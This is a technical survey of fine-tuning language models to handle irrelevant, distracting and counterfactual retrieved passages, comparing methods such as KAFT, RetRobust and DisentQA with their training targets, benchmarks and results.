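# Training language models on noisy, distractor and counterfactual retrieved passages

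## How a noisy training example is built, and what it could teach

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question together with passages that a search system has found in a document collection. Without passages, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it can recall from its weights, and that memory has gaps, contains errors and goes out of date. Retrieved passages fill some of the gaps, but search systems make mistakes, and a bad passage can lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right from memory. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that could name the actor playing Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* until it received a passage about an actor in a different role.

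One remedy is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a small, purpose-made set of examples. Researchers include bad passages in these examples so that the model learns to cope with them. The model then tends to score higher when given bad passages. This may be because it has learned to use passages that support an answer and ignore those that do not (selective use of context), or because it now relies less on every passage, good or bad (general disregard of context).

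### From question to training example

A RAG system has two parts, a retriever and a generator. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that searches English Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words. In this version, a neural network turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and turns the question into another. The retriever ranks the passages by the dot product of the two vectors and passes the top few to the generator. The generator, a language model, receives an instruction, the passages and the question as a single text. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step the probability of every possible next token given all the text so far.

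The ranking measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it contains the answer, so misleading passages collect near the top. The generator has no separate channel for evidence. Its next-token probabilities combine information from the prompt and the weights, and nothing in the design forces it to use a passage or marks one as reliable. The model can answer wrongly even when the passage contains the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues show a prompt whose only passage says that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian. Asked who owned the ship before Han Solo, the model answers "Han Solo".

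Fine-tuning works on the weights. Each training example pairs an input (passages and question) with a training target, the answer that the model is trained to give for that input. The training program computes a loss and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, write the standard loss in a form equivalent to this:

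loss = −(1/|y|) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | passages, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y is the target, |y| is its length in tokens, and the sum runs over those tokens. The loss is small when the model gives the target a high probability, regardless of how the model arrived there. If recalling the answer lowers the loss as much as reading it in the passage does, this loss does not favour reading. It also doesn't take much data to change a model's behaviour. Yoran and colleagues used 1,000 questions for their simplest task, and training took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

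### Four passages for one question

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" The correct answer in its data is Hungary. The gold and counterfactual passages below are shortened from the paper, and the other two were written for illustration.

- **Gold passage:** In February 1991 ministers of the remaining Pact countries met in Hungary and declared the alliance disbanded. *(It contains the correct answer and supports it.)*
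- **Irrelevant passage:** Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon in a card game. *(It is on another subject. Experimenters usually take such passages from the search results for a different question.)*
- **Distractor passage:** Eight states founded the Warsaw Pact in May 1955 by signing a treaty in the Polish capital. *(It is on the subject and even points to a country, but it does not contain the answer.)*
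- **Counterfactual passage:** In February 1991 ministers of the remaining Pact countries met in Russia and declared the alliance disbanded. *(It supports a false answer.)*

Li and colleagues made counterfactual passages in bulk with a language model. They prompted it with examples of real and fake answers to get a plausible fake answer, then replaced every occurrence of the true answer in the passage with the fake one.

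The boundaries are less clear in practice, because a passage can contain the right word without answering the question, as "Hungary joined the Warsaw Pact in 1955" does. Li and colleagues therefore count a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer, and they found that a simple search for the answer string let through a large fraction of passages that fail this test. Fang and colleagues use a looser standard, identifying gold passages by the presence of the correct answer.

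Papers also use different names for these passages. Li and colleagues use "irrelevant" for both distractors, which they call hard, and off-subject passages, which they call easy. Fang and colleagues call distractors "relevant retrieval noise". *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models use context, takes many of its "irrelevant" passages from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage, which makes them distractors in the terms used above. So a reported gain on "irrelevant context" can refer to quite different kinds of passages.

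This matters because some passages do more harm than others. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures how distracting a passage is for a given question and model. Fine-tuning on passages chosen for being strongly distracting raised accuracy by up to 7.5% over fine-tuning on conventional RAG data. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the variation in a small demonstration on a single fact. It puts different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and records the change in the model's raw score (its logit) for "Berlin". A sentence with the correct answer raised the score by 4.8, and one naming Munich lowered it by 2.6. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1 and a longer sentence about computers by 2.3, although neither names a rival capital. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, apparently because it serves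 as a worked example of the task.

One-line prompts differ greatly from retrieved passages, so those magnitudes should not be carried over. But a passage's type has no fixed effect in full RAG prompts either. Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding random documents could improve accuracy by up to 35%, while high-ranking documents without the answer reduced it.

### The same passage with different targets

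After a trainer puts one of the three bad passages into a prompt with the Warsaw Pact question, the training example still needs a target.

"Hungary" is the obvious target. If the prompt also contains the gold passage, the model can find this answer there. Otherwise, it can answer only from memory. The trainer can then use the reference answer as the target, whether or not the model knows it, or can first ask the model the question with no passage and use its closed-book answer, even if that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues use the closed-book answer for irrelevant passages.

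The target for the counterfactual passage could also be "Russia". Training on that target teaches the model to follow the text over its memory, which is desirable when the documents are newer than the model but harmful when they contain errors.

The remaining option is to abstain, and there are two rules for when to do so. Cuconasu and colleagues instruct the model to reply "NO-RES" if none of the documents contains the answer, so a model that has memorized the fact about Hungary but is given only the Han Solo passage should reply "NO-RES". That reply would be an error under the other rule, which allows abstention only when neither the passages nor the model's memory supplies the answer.

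One counterfactual passage can train a model to follow the text, resist it or withhold an answer, depending on the target the trainer writes. Li and colleagues come close to a controlled test of this. In one condition, which they call noisy fine-tuning, the target was always the reference answer, whatever the passage. In another, the target for irrelevant passages was the model's own closed-book answer. Neither condition included counterfactual examples in training. The researchers then tested the models with counterfactual passages on questions the models could answer from memory, and counted how often the output followed the passage. PaLM 62B, a Google model, followed it 15% of the time after noisy fine-tuning and 33% with closed-book targets. The smaller T5 XXL did so 37% and 54% of the time. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the closed-book targets also carried a short tag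 marking the passage as irrelevant. Still, a change made mostly in the targets had a large effect on how often the models followed a passage that did contain an answer.

A correct answer can be a bad target if the model did not already know it. If the model knew that the answer was Hungary, pairing an irrelevant passage with the target "Hungary" rewards recall, as intended, though a model that ignored all passages would do equally well on the example. If it did not know, the answer is in neither the passage nor its memory, so the loss can fall only if the model memorises the fact or becomes more likely to guess. Either way, the example pairs a passage with an unrelated answer. Because of this risk, Yoran and colleagues removed single-passage questions that a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters could not answer. However, the model they were training had 13 billion, and they acknowledge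 that in some cases the answer may be in neither the passage nor its memory.

Examples with good passages can also teach a model to ignore its context. When the model already knows the answer, it can solve the example without reading the gold passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites 2024 work by Goyal and colleagues in which training data with a large share of such examples made models rely more on memory and ignore the context. Ordinary instruction data may have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examines three widely used kinds of training set and finds few examples whose answer depends on text the user supplied. It hypothesizes that models learn from this to give the user's text less weight.

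Training can also have the opposite effect. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt held eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's own field. Training with more documents from that field raised accuracy when the test documents supported the correct answer, but lowered it when they supported a wrong answer or when the test included no documents. The models trained on eight off-field documents therefore resisted misleading text better but benefited less from helpful text, a drawback of noisy training that a test with only misleading documents would have missed.

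### Noise beside a gold passage and noise alone

Papers on "noise robustness" often merge two set-ups that require different behavior from the model. In one, the model sees a bad passage beside a gold passage and has to choose between them, while in the other it sees only the bad passage and has to recall the answer or abstain.

Fang and colleagues keep only questions for which the retriever found at least two gold passages. Each noisy prompt, in training and in testing, combines a gold passage with an irrelevant, distractor or counterfactual one. They therefore test how the trained model chooses between gold and noisy passages, but not what it does when the search has found nothing useful. For single-step questions, Yoran and colleagues show the model one passage at a time, which may be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. The model often sees a noisy passage without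 a gold one, but the training target is always the correct answer.

The model can learn a different shortcut from each set-up. If every training prompt contains a gold passage, the model can learn that some passage always holds the answer. That rule fails when the only passage is the one about the founding treaty and the model extracts "Poland". If many training prompts contain a lone bad passage with the correct answer as target, the model can learn that passages are of little use. A high score on prompts with both gold and noise rules out complete disregard of the passages if it is well above the closed-book score, but a high score on noise alone does not.

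When a counterfactual passage appears beside the original, as with the Russia and Hungary passages, there is no reason in what they say to prefer either one. A model that reliably picks Hungary must be using something else, perhaps its memory or traces of the editing, such as a name that doesn't fit the surrounding sentences. Success in this condition is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than success with a distractor, where only the gold passage answers the question.

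### What a test has to include

In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly from memory, 80 with gold passages and 25 with irrelevant ones. Two groups fine-tune it on noisy examples, producing models A and B. Model A scores 80 with gold passages and 40 with irrelevant ones. Model B scores 40 with both, and gives the same answers whichever passage it receives. Both models gained 15 points on irrelevant passages and now do as well with them as with no passage, so both would usually be called robust. But B now ignores the passages, and its score with gold passages has halved. At least 40 of A's 80 correct answers with gold passages must come from the passages, since memory can account for no more than 40.

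An average over realistic search results may also fail to show that B ignores its passages. If a share *g* of questions comes with a gold passage and the rest with irrelevant ones, the untrained model scores 25 + 55*g*, while B scores 40 regardless of *g*. B therefore looks like an improvement if the retriever finds a gold passage for fewer than about 27% of questions.

Further conditions separate further kinds of model. Suppose model C has learned to ignore passages on other subjects but still extracts an answer from anything on the subject. The full set of invented scores, in correct answers out of 100, might look like this:

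| Passage in the test | Before training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gold | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Irrelevant | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Distractor | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The gold condition reveals that B ignores the passages. Only the distractor condition distinguishes A from C, so a test that uses only random passages as noise would pass a model that fails on the errors search engines make most often. B does best on counterfactual passages, answering correctly 40 times without reading them, while A repeats the error because a lone false passage looks just like a gold one. Counting correct answers on false passages therefore rewards a model for ignoring all passages, and counting answers that follow the passage penalises it, so both counts are useful.

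Hagström and colleagues build this distinction into their score. With a gold or conflicting passage, the model earns a point for giving the answer the passage supports. With an irrelevant passage, it earns a point for repeating the answer it gave before it saw any passage, right or wrong. The score therefore measures how the model uses context, not whether its answer is true. They applied it to seven techniques, including fine-tuning, and found gains on some types of passage and losses on others. On their two more realistic datasets, the net changes were close to zero.

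Fine-tuning can also change closed-book accuracy, meaning accuracy without passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Yoran and colleagues measured 29.6% exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference) for a prompted Llama-2-13B without passages. After fine-tuning on data with no passages, the model scored 34.1% on the same test. A similar gain on irrelevant passages could therefore come from practice with the question format rather than from learning to handle noise. To check, researchers should retest the trained model without passages, ideally alongside a control model fine-tuned on the same questions without passages.

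Totals can also hide changes in individual answers, so it helps to compare answers question by question. In an early example from *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), the model received a passage from a different question of the same type, containing a plausible wrong answer. Its output improved on 3.3% of questions and got worse on 3.7%, so the net loss was only 0.4 points even though 7% of questions were affected.

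## Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT): different answers for false and for irrelevant passages

Li and colleagues at Google developed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) to give a single model two properties, which they call controllability and robustness. Controllability means that the model follows a passage that answers the question, even when the passage contradicts its memory. Robustness means that it falls back on memory when the passage does not answer the question.

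### Entity substitution

The controllability half builds on work by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021). In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, they took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another of the same type. "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan". They then asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War. Counting only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, they calculated a memorization ratio:

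memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions where the model kept the original answer ("Germany"), and pₛ is the share where it switched to the substitute ("Taiwan").

Their main model was T5, a Google language model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions with the top search result as the passage. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not occurred in training. Much of the memory that competed with the passage therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning. The ratio also rose with model size. On training questions and on test questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

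Longpre and colleagues also trained models on lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often. The worse the training passages were, the more often the model gave its memorized answer when the test passage gave a different one. Training on gold passages made this less common. Every test passage supported an answer, so the models trained on worse passages had become less likely to use good evidence.

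To remedy this, Longpre and colleagues copied training passages that contained the answer, replaced the answer with a substitute, and trained the model to give the substitute. They added a quarter as many edited passages as there were examples in the original training set. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and to below 2% on every other test set. With unedited passages, exact match rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on test questions with unfamiliar answers but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on training questions, as would be expected if the model relied less on memorized answers.

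The tests contained no irrelevant passages, so they could not show whether the retrained model would now copy from any passage, even an irrelevant one. They also used one passage at a time, which may overstate memorization, because *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports low memorization when the model receives several retrieved passages.

### Two equations and four targets

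KAFT adds a rule for irrelevant passages. Li and colleagues rank the possible sources of an answer as follows:

relevant passage > the model's own memory > irrelevant passage

Write M for the pretrained model, M′ for the fine-tuned one, q for the question, c for the passage and a for the answer that the passage supports. The label r is 1 if the passage entails an answer and 0 if it does not. The training goal is then:

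r = 1: M′(c + q) = a

r = 0: M′(c + q) = M(q)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, and M(q) is the pretrained model's closed-book answer. Applied to the Warsaw Pact question, the equations give these targets:

| Passage | Training target |
|---|---|
| Gold | Hungary (from context) |
| Counterfactual | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant or distractor | The closed-book answer (irrelevant context) |
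| None | The closed-book answer (empty context) |

The prompt does not include r, so the model has to infer it from the question and passage. It writes the inferred value in brackets after the answer. Li and colleagues added this label to make the output easier to interpret. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the label can't influence the answer before it, but training on the label may still affect what the model learns.

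A counterfactual passage counts as relevant because it entails an answer, so KAFT deliberately trains models to repeat false statements. Li and colleagues wanted models to accept corrections to outdated memory. They suggest a later version could rank several sources by trustworthiness, with some above the model's memory and others below it.

To obtain M(q), the pretrained model's own answer to a question, the researchers prompted the model with a few sample questions and answers. Some of the samples were questions the model could not answer, paired with "I don't know" or a question mark. When the model gave either of these responses to a new question, they recorded "unsure" as the target. The target for an irrelevant passage can therefore be a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Because the targets differ from model to model, each model needs its own training set.

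### Where the examples came from

The passages came from four public datasets. SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, has about 68% of the sampling weight. Its human annotators marked which questions the accompanying passage cannot answer, and Li and colleagues used the passages paired with those questions as distractors, or "hard" irrelevant passages. They drew "easy" irrelevant passages at random from elsewhere in the same dataset.

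T-REx links facts in a knowledge base to sentences. The researchers hid one entity in a statement and asked the model to supply it. They placed the full statement among unrelated ones in random order, so the model had to find the useful sentence. QASC contains multiple-choice questions that each require two facts. The researchers mixed one of the two gold facts into a set of retrieved statements, which often included the other fact or an equivalent. QASC is the only one of the four datasets without counterfactual passages.

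TriviaQA was the hardest to use because it has no human-labelled gold passages, only search results. Li and colleagues counted a result as relevant if it contained the answer, shared enough words with the question and passed a check by a model trained to recognise entailment. They used results with no known wording of the answer as hard irrelevant passages.

Counterfactual passages make up only about 5% of the mixture by sampling weight. To check whether the models had memorised the false answers, Li and colleagues asked the training questions again without passages and counted how often the reply matched the false answer. For T5 XL, which changed most, the rate rose from 6.1% before KAFT to 7.2% after. For PaLM 540B, the largest model, it rose from 0.6% to 0.7%.

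### Results on T5 and PaLM

The controllability test used TriviaQA questions that all five pretrained models (two T5 and three PaLM) could answer from memory. Each question came with a counterfactual passage, and the model passed if its output contained more than 80% of the words in the false answer. The robustness test used unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, and the model passed if fewer than half the words in its output appeared in the passage, ignoring common words such as "the".

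After KAFT, PaLM 540B's controllability was 24 times as high as after noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the reference answer. Its robustness was six times as high as after noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times as high as before any fine-tuning. Because neither rate can exceed 100%, the noisily fine-tuned model followed the counterfactual passage at most about 4% of the time and avoided extracting an answer from the irrelevant passage at most about 17% of the time. The two fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary passages.

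Noisy fine-tuning did badly on both the controllability and robustness tests, which is odd because a model that simply ignored the passages should have been robust. A likely explanation is that the tests use different kinds of question. The model can easily answer the controllability questions from memory. The robustness questions include "How has British art survived in Normandy?", paired with a passage about Norman art in Britain, for which the model has little to recall. A noisily trained T5 XXL answered "stonework or metalwork", which the passage says of Norman art. So noisy training seems to have produced a model that answers from memory when its memory is strong and takes words from the passage when it is weak, whether or not the passage is relevant.

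The KAFT version of T5 XXL answered "In museums (irrelevant context)". This is a guess, but it counts as a success because the words did not come from the passage. The robustness score therefore measures only whether the model avoids taking its answer from the passage, so a model could score well by guessing or abstaining.

Relevant-only fine-tuning, which uses only gold passages and correct answers, gave better controllability than noisy fine-tuning but the worst robustness of all. Li and colleagues also say that counterfactual fine-tuning, the method of Longpre and colleagues, gives controllability but not robustness. They list no separate model trained that way among their baselines, so the evidence for this is less direct. For T5 XXL, reducing or removing KAFT's irrelevant examples severely reduced robustness, and doing the same to its counterfactual examples severely reduced controllability.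 Including the counterfactual examples slightly reduced robustness.

High scores on both tests are good evidence that a model uses passages selectively, since a model that ignored or copied every passage could not achieve them. But this evidence is limited because the test passages resemble the training passages. The distractors in both sets came from SQuAD 2.0, and a language model generated the false answers in both, although Li and colleagues used separate entities in the training and test prompts that generated those answers.

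### Why the correct answer can be the wrong target

The most instructive result comes from models trained without any counterfactual passages. The comparison described earlier, in which closed-book targets raised PaLM 62B's controllability from 15% to 33%, is part of a series of four training mixtures. The scores are the percentages of counterfactual passages that the model followed:

| Training mixture, no counterfactual passages | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
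|---|---|---|
| Reference answer for every passage | 15 | 37 |
| Closed-book answer for irrelevant passages; relevance judged by string match | 20 | 51 |
| Closed-book answer for irrelevant passages; stricter relevance filter | 33 | 54 |
| As above, without TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

Going down the table, fewer training prompts have a target answer that the passage doesn't support. Each reduction made the models more likely to follow a relevant passage. Even the choice of filter mattered, because a string match can let through a passage that only mentions the answer. The model is then trained to output "Hungary (from context)" for a passage that doesn't show the answer is Hungary.

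This is because, with closed-book targets, one rule fits every correctly labelled example: give the passage's answer if there is one, and otherwise answer as if there were no passage. A model that learns this rule reaches a low loss. With reference answers as targets, the rule fails whenever the passage is irrelevant and the model does not know the answer, so the loss on those examples stays high and keeps changing the weights.

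Some of those changes also affect how the model uses good passages. The model can memorise the missing fact, which then competes with what later passages say. This would fit the high memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues found on training questions. The model can also learn to rely less on passages in general, since copying from these ones never lowers the loss. This will affect relevant passages too if the model cannot reliably tell them from irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to training on irrelevant passages paired with answers the model did not know, but their experiments do not separate these two explanations.

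Relatively few examples produced the effect. The pretrained model already answered most of the irrelevant and empty examples correctly, so both schemes give the same answer for those. Based on the published sampling weights, the answers differ in only about one training example in seven. TriviaQA carries only about a tenth of the weight in the full mixture, yet removing it raised PaLM 62B's score by 19 points. Because the test questions also come from TriviaQA, removing it takes away practice in recalling the answers to similar questions as well as poorly labelled passages, and the lost practice may account for some of the rise.

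Closed-book targets also preserve the model's errors. If the model's closed-book answer is that the Warsaw Pact dissolved in Poland, KAFT trains it to keep giving that answer whenever the passage is irrelevant, so the method cannot make the model more accurate on such prompts. Someone who cares only about correct answers might prefer to train on reference answers, restricted to questions the model already answers correctly. This is close to the filter that Yoran and colleagues use in their recipe, RetRobust. The CUB benchmark, which tests KAFT-style training among other techniques, follows KAFT in scoring a model on whether it keeps its closed-book answer when the passage is irrelevant.

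### Two answers instead of one

KAFT makes the model choose between its memory and the passage. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) instead trained T5 to give two answers to every question, a contextual answer based on the passage and a parametric answer based on memory. If a passage is edited to say that Brazil, rather than Ukraine, lies between Belarus and Romania, the contextual target is "Brazil" and the parametric target is "Ukraine". With a random passage or none, the contextual target is "unanswerable" and the parametric target is still "Ukraine".

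The researchers used Natural Questions with gold passages and trained versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5 on different mixtures of data. On counterfactual passages, where the false answer in the text counts as correct, the full mixture raised accuracy from 66.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.9%. Accuracy on unedited passages fell from 79.3% to 78.1%.

Their ablation shows that training on irrelevant passages may not be enough to teach a model to recognise irrelevance. One two-answer model was trained on gold, random and empty passages but no counterfactual ones. Although more than 85,000 of its training examples paired a random passage with "unanswerable" as the contextual target, it gave that answer for only 35.6% of random test passages. Adding about 30,000 counterfactual examples raised the figure to 99.5%.

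This result makes sense because the first mixture has no counterfactual passages, so the answer in the passage and the answer the model is asked to remember are always the same. The model can therefore fill both slots from memory whenever it recalls an answer. It appears to have done so, since its two answers were identical every time it failed to reply "unanswerable", and most of these answers did not come from the random passage. Counterfactual examples make this shortcut fail because the two slots then need different answers. A model may therefore need examples in which the passage contradicts its memory before it can learn when a passage is useless.

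The parametric answers are less convincing as a record of what the model had memorized. Their training target is always the dataset's answer rather than the model's own closed-book answer, so training can add new answers to memory. With random passages, the full model's parametric answer was correct for 30.2% of questions overall, but for only 7.1% of those whose answers had not appeared in the training data. Neeman and colleagues note that the models strongly tend to repeat answers from fine-tuning. Counterfactual passages also raised parametric accuracy to 44.7%, possibly because the rest of their text contains hints about the true answer.

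The researchers acknowledge that all their irrelevant passages were on unrelated subjects, and that distractors would be harder than the random passages on which the model scored near-perfectly. They also suspect that the model can spot unnatural wording in edited text, since it was more accurate with counterfactual passages than with real ones.

### KAFT as a baseline on newer models

Later work has treated the two aims as partly in conflict. *Parenting* (2024) describes the training signals for following and ignoring passages as contradictory, and trains a separate group of parameters on each kind of example. As a baseline, it applies KAFT to all the parameters alike. *KnowPO* (2024) also compares its method with KAFT and measures the two aims separately. On irrelevant passages, it counts how often the answer matches the model's parametric memory, a stricter test than checking that the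 words did not come from the passage.

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed comparison, but of only one aim. They switch off eight of the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network thought to hold most of its factual memory) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tune the model to prefer the passage. They compare this method with KAFT and with standard fine-tuning on questions and passages.

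Their own benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, collects questions that the model consistently gets wrong from memory and pairs them with passages containing the correct answer. This is a more realistic conflict than an edited passage, because here the text is right and the model is mistaken. A second benchmark, ConFiQA, uses counterfactual passages. The scores below show how often the output agreed with the passage, in percent, averaged over the subsets of each benchmark:

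| Test | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | KAFT | ParamMute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFaithfulQA, one gold passage | 63.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| ConFiQA, counterfactual passages | 15.2 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| CoFaithfulQA, gold passage and two retrieved | 60.6 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 71.1 |

KAFT still worked well on a newer model. On ConFiQA, its answers matched the passage more often than those of any other method tested, including ParamMute, although ParamMute produced the model's remembered answer less often. But standard fine-tuning accounts for most of KAFT's improvement in every comparison. On FaithEval, another test with counterfactual passages, KAFT scored 65.2% with Llama and 60.4% with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 63.2% and 59.7% for standard fine-tuning.

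The last row of the table shows the noisy-retrieval test. In both training and testing, the model received the gold passage and the top two search results in random order. KAFT beat standard fine-tuning by only 0.4 points overall and did worse on three of the six subsets. One reason may be that the standard model was trained on the same noisy prompts, so it was also trained to choose the gold passage from among three.

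These results provide little evidence about KAFT's second equation. Huang and colleagues describe their KAFT data as a mixture of factual and counterfactual examples and mention neither irrelevant passages nor closed-book targets. Their version is therefore closer to the mixed training of Longpre and colleagues than to the full KAFT recipe. Their noisy test also always includes the gold passage, so the model never has to answer from memory.

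ParamMute would probably struggle if it did. With the eight layers switched off, it scored 9.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without passages, compared with 64.1% for standard fine-tuning. Switching the layers back on at test time raised the score to 63.7%, but deciding when to do so requires knowing whether the retrieved passages are useful.

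## RetRobust: mixing top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages

RetRobust, the recipe of Yoran and colleagues, takes ordinary pairs of questions and answers, attaches passages of varying quality from a search engine, and always trains the model to give the correct answer. Unlike KAFT, it does not need a relevance label for every passage, counterfactual passages, or a new set of closed-book answers for each model. It also needs far less data. RetRobust starts from 1,000 single-step questions or about 500 multi-step ones, while KAFT's training set has over 200,000 examples, according to Yoran and colleagues.

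Under RetRobust's definition, a model is retrieval-robust if relevant passages improve its performance and irrelevant passages do not hurt it. Testing both conditions therefore rules out a model that ignores context in general. The definition is looser than KAFT's two equations because it concerns overall performance, where changes in individual answers can cancel out.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, start from the same definition but compare answers question by question. Their no-degradation rate is:

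NDR = (1/Z) · Σ 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

Here f(q, k, o) is the score on question q with k documents in order o, f(q, 0) is the score with no documents, and Z is the number of combinations tested. The bracket is 1 if the documents did not lower the score and 0 if they did. This rate covers only half of the definition, since a model that always gave its closed-book answer would score 100%.

### How bad passages mislead an untrained model

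Yoran and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-13B and five question sets. Natural Questions needs one search per question, while the other four sets are multi-hop, meaning that the model has to combine several facts. The wording shows what the steps are in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle ("Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?"), but the model has to infer them in StrategyQA and Fermi ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"). For multi-hop questions, the model writes an intermediate question, receives a passage for it, answers it and repeats the process until it reaches a final answer, so one bad passage can lead to errors in every later step.

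The passages came from Google searches aimed at Wikipedia. A top-ranked passage is the first result. A low-ranked passage is the last result the search returned, at rank 9.3 on average. A random passage is the first result for a different question.

Before any training, the researchers prompted the model with a few worked examples. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.6% exact match without passages. With random passages, it scored 28.2% when the worked examples contained no passages, but only 17.2% when each example included a top-ranked passage. A few examples with top-ranked passages were enough to make the model rely too heavily on whatever passages it received.

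The researchers read 240 cases in which the prompted model was scored correct without a passage but incorrect with a low-ranked or random one. The passage had caused a real error in 73% of them. In the rest, either the new answer was also acceptable or the original answer had been right only by luck. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked passages, so these errors mostly came from copying a plausible answer. With random passages the figure was 37%, so the model more often gave a wrong answer that the passage did not contain.

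On multi-hop questions, the passages also disrupted how the model broke the question into steps. With low-ranked passages, 68% of the errors on 2WikiMQA were in intermediate answers, but on StrategyQA, where the model has to devise the steps itself, 77% were in intermediate questions. With random passages, the model failed to reach an answer within five steps on 37.0% of 2WikiMQA questions, compared with 0.4% with top-ranked passages, usually because it had entered a loop. Training on the format might fix this without teaching the model anything about relevance.

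### Filtering passages by entailment

For people who cannot train the model, Yoran and colleagues tried a filter. The language model answers each question twice, with and without passages. A much smaller model, BART-Large with 407 million parameters, then estimates the probability that the passage entails the combined question and answer. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the answer based on the passage; otherwise it uses the answer produced without passages. For a multi-hop question, every intermediate question and answer must also meet this threshold.

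The scores below come from a prompt whose worked examples mixed top-ranked and low-ranked passages. The metric is exact match for Natural Questions and StrategyQA, F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) for 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle, and closeness in order of magnitude for Fermi.

| Dataset | No passage | Top-ranked | Top-ranked, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
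| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

The filter removed almost all the harm from random passages. It also helped with top-ranked passages on StrategyQA and Fermi, where even the top search result lowered the score. But it also removed two thirds of the benefit of retrieval on 2WikiMQA and about a third on Natural Questions.

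The filter was too strict. On 2WikiMQA with top-ranked passages, it put the probability of entailment below one third for 83.0% of questions, yet retrieval raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases from each dataset in which the probability was low but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the filter was wrong and the passage did entail the answer. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the chain of steps was right although the passage did not fully support it, which can happen when a model combines a passage with its own memory. Requiring every step to pass probably made the filter stricter still, because a filter that accepts each sound step 80% of the time accepts a chain of three independent steps only 51% of the time.

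### Building the training set

The fine-tuned model has no separate filter, so it has to learn from examples which passages are useful. Each training question, or each step of a multi-hop question, comes with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, chosen with equal probability. For an intermediate step, the training target is the correct next step.

Multi-hop training needs the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Yoran and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters to generate these steps without giving it any passages. A correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps, especially for yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. The 2WikiMQA data include the intermediate answers, so they discarded any chain of steps that did not contain them. For StrategyQA they used only the final answer, so they generated five chains per question and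 kept the main one only if all five reached the same correct answer. They checked 50 chains from each dataset by hand and found more than 95% correct for 2WikiMQA and about 90% for StrategyQA. Splitting the chains into steps produced 1,539 training examples from 500 questions in 2WikiMQA and 1,584 from 414 questions in StrategyQA.

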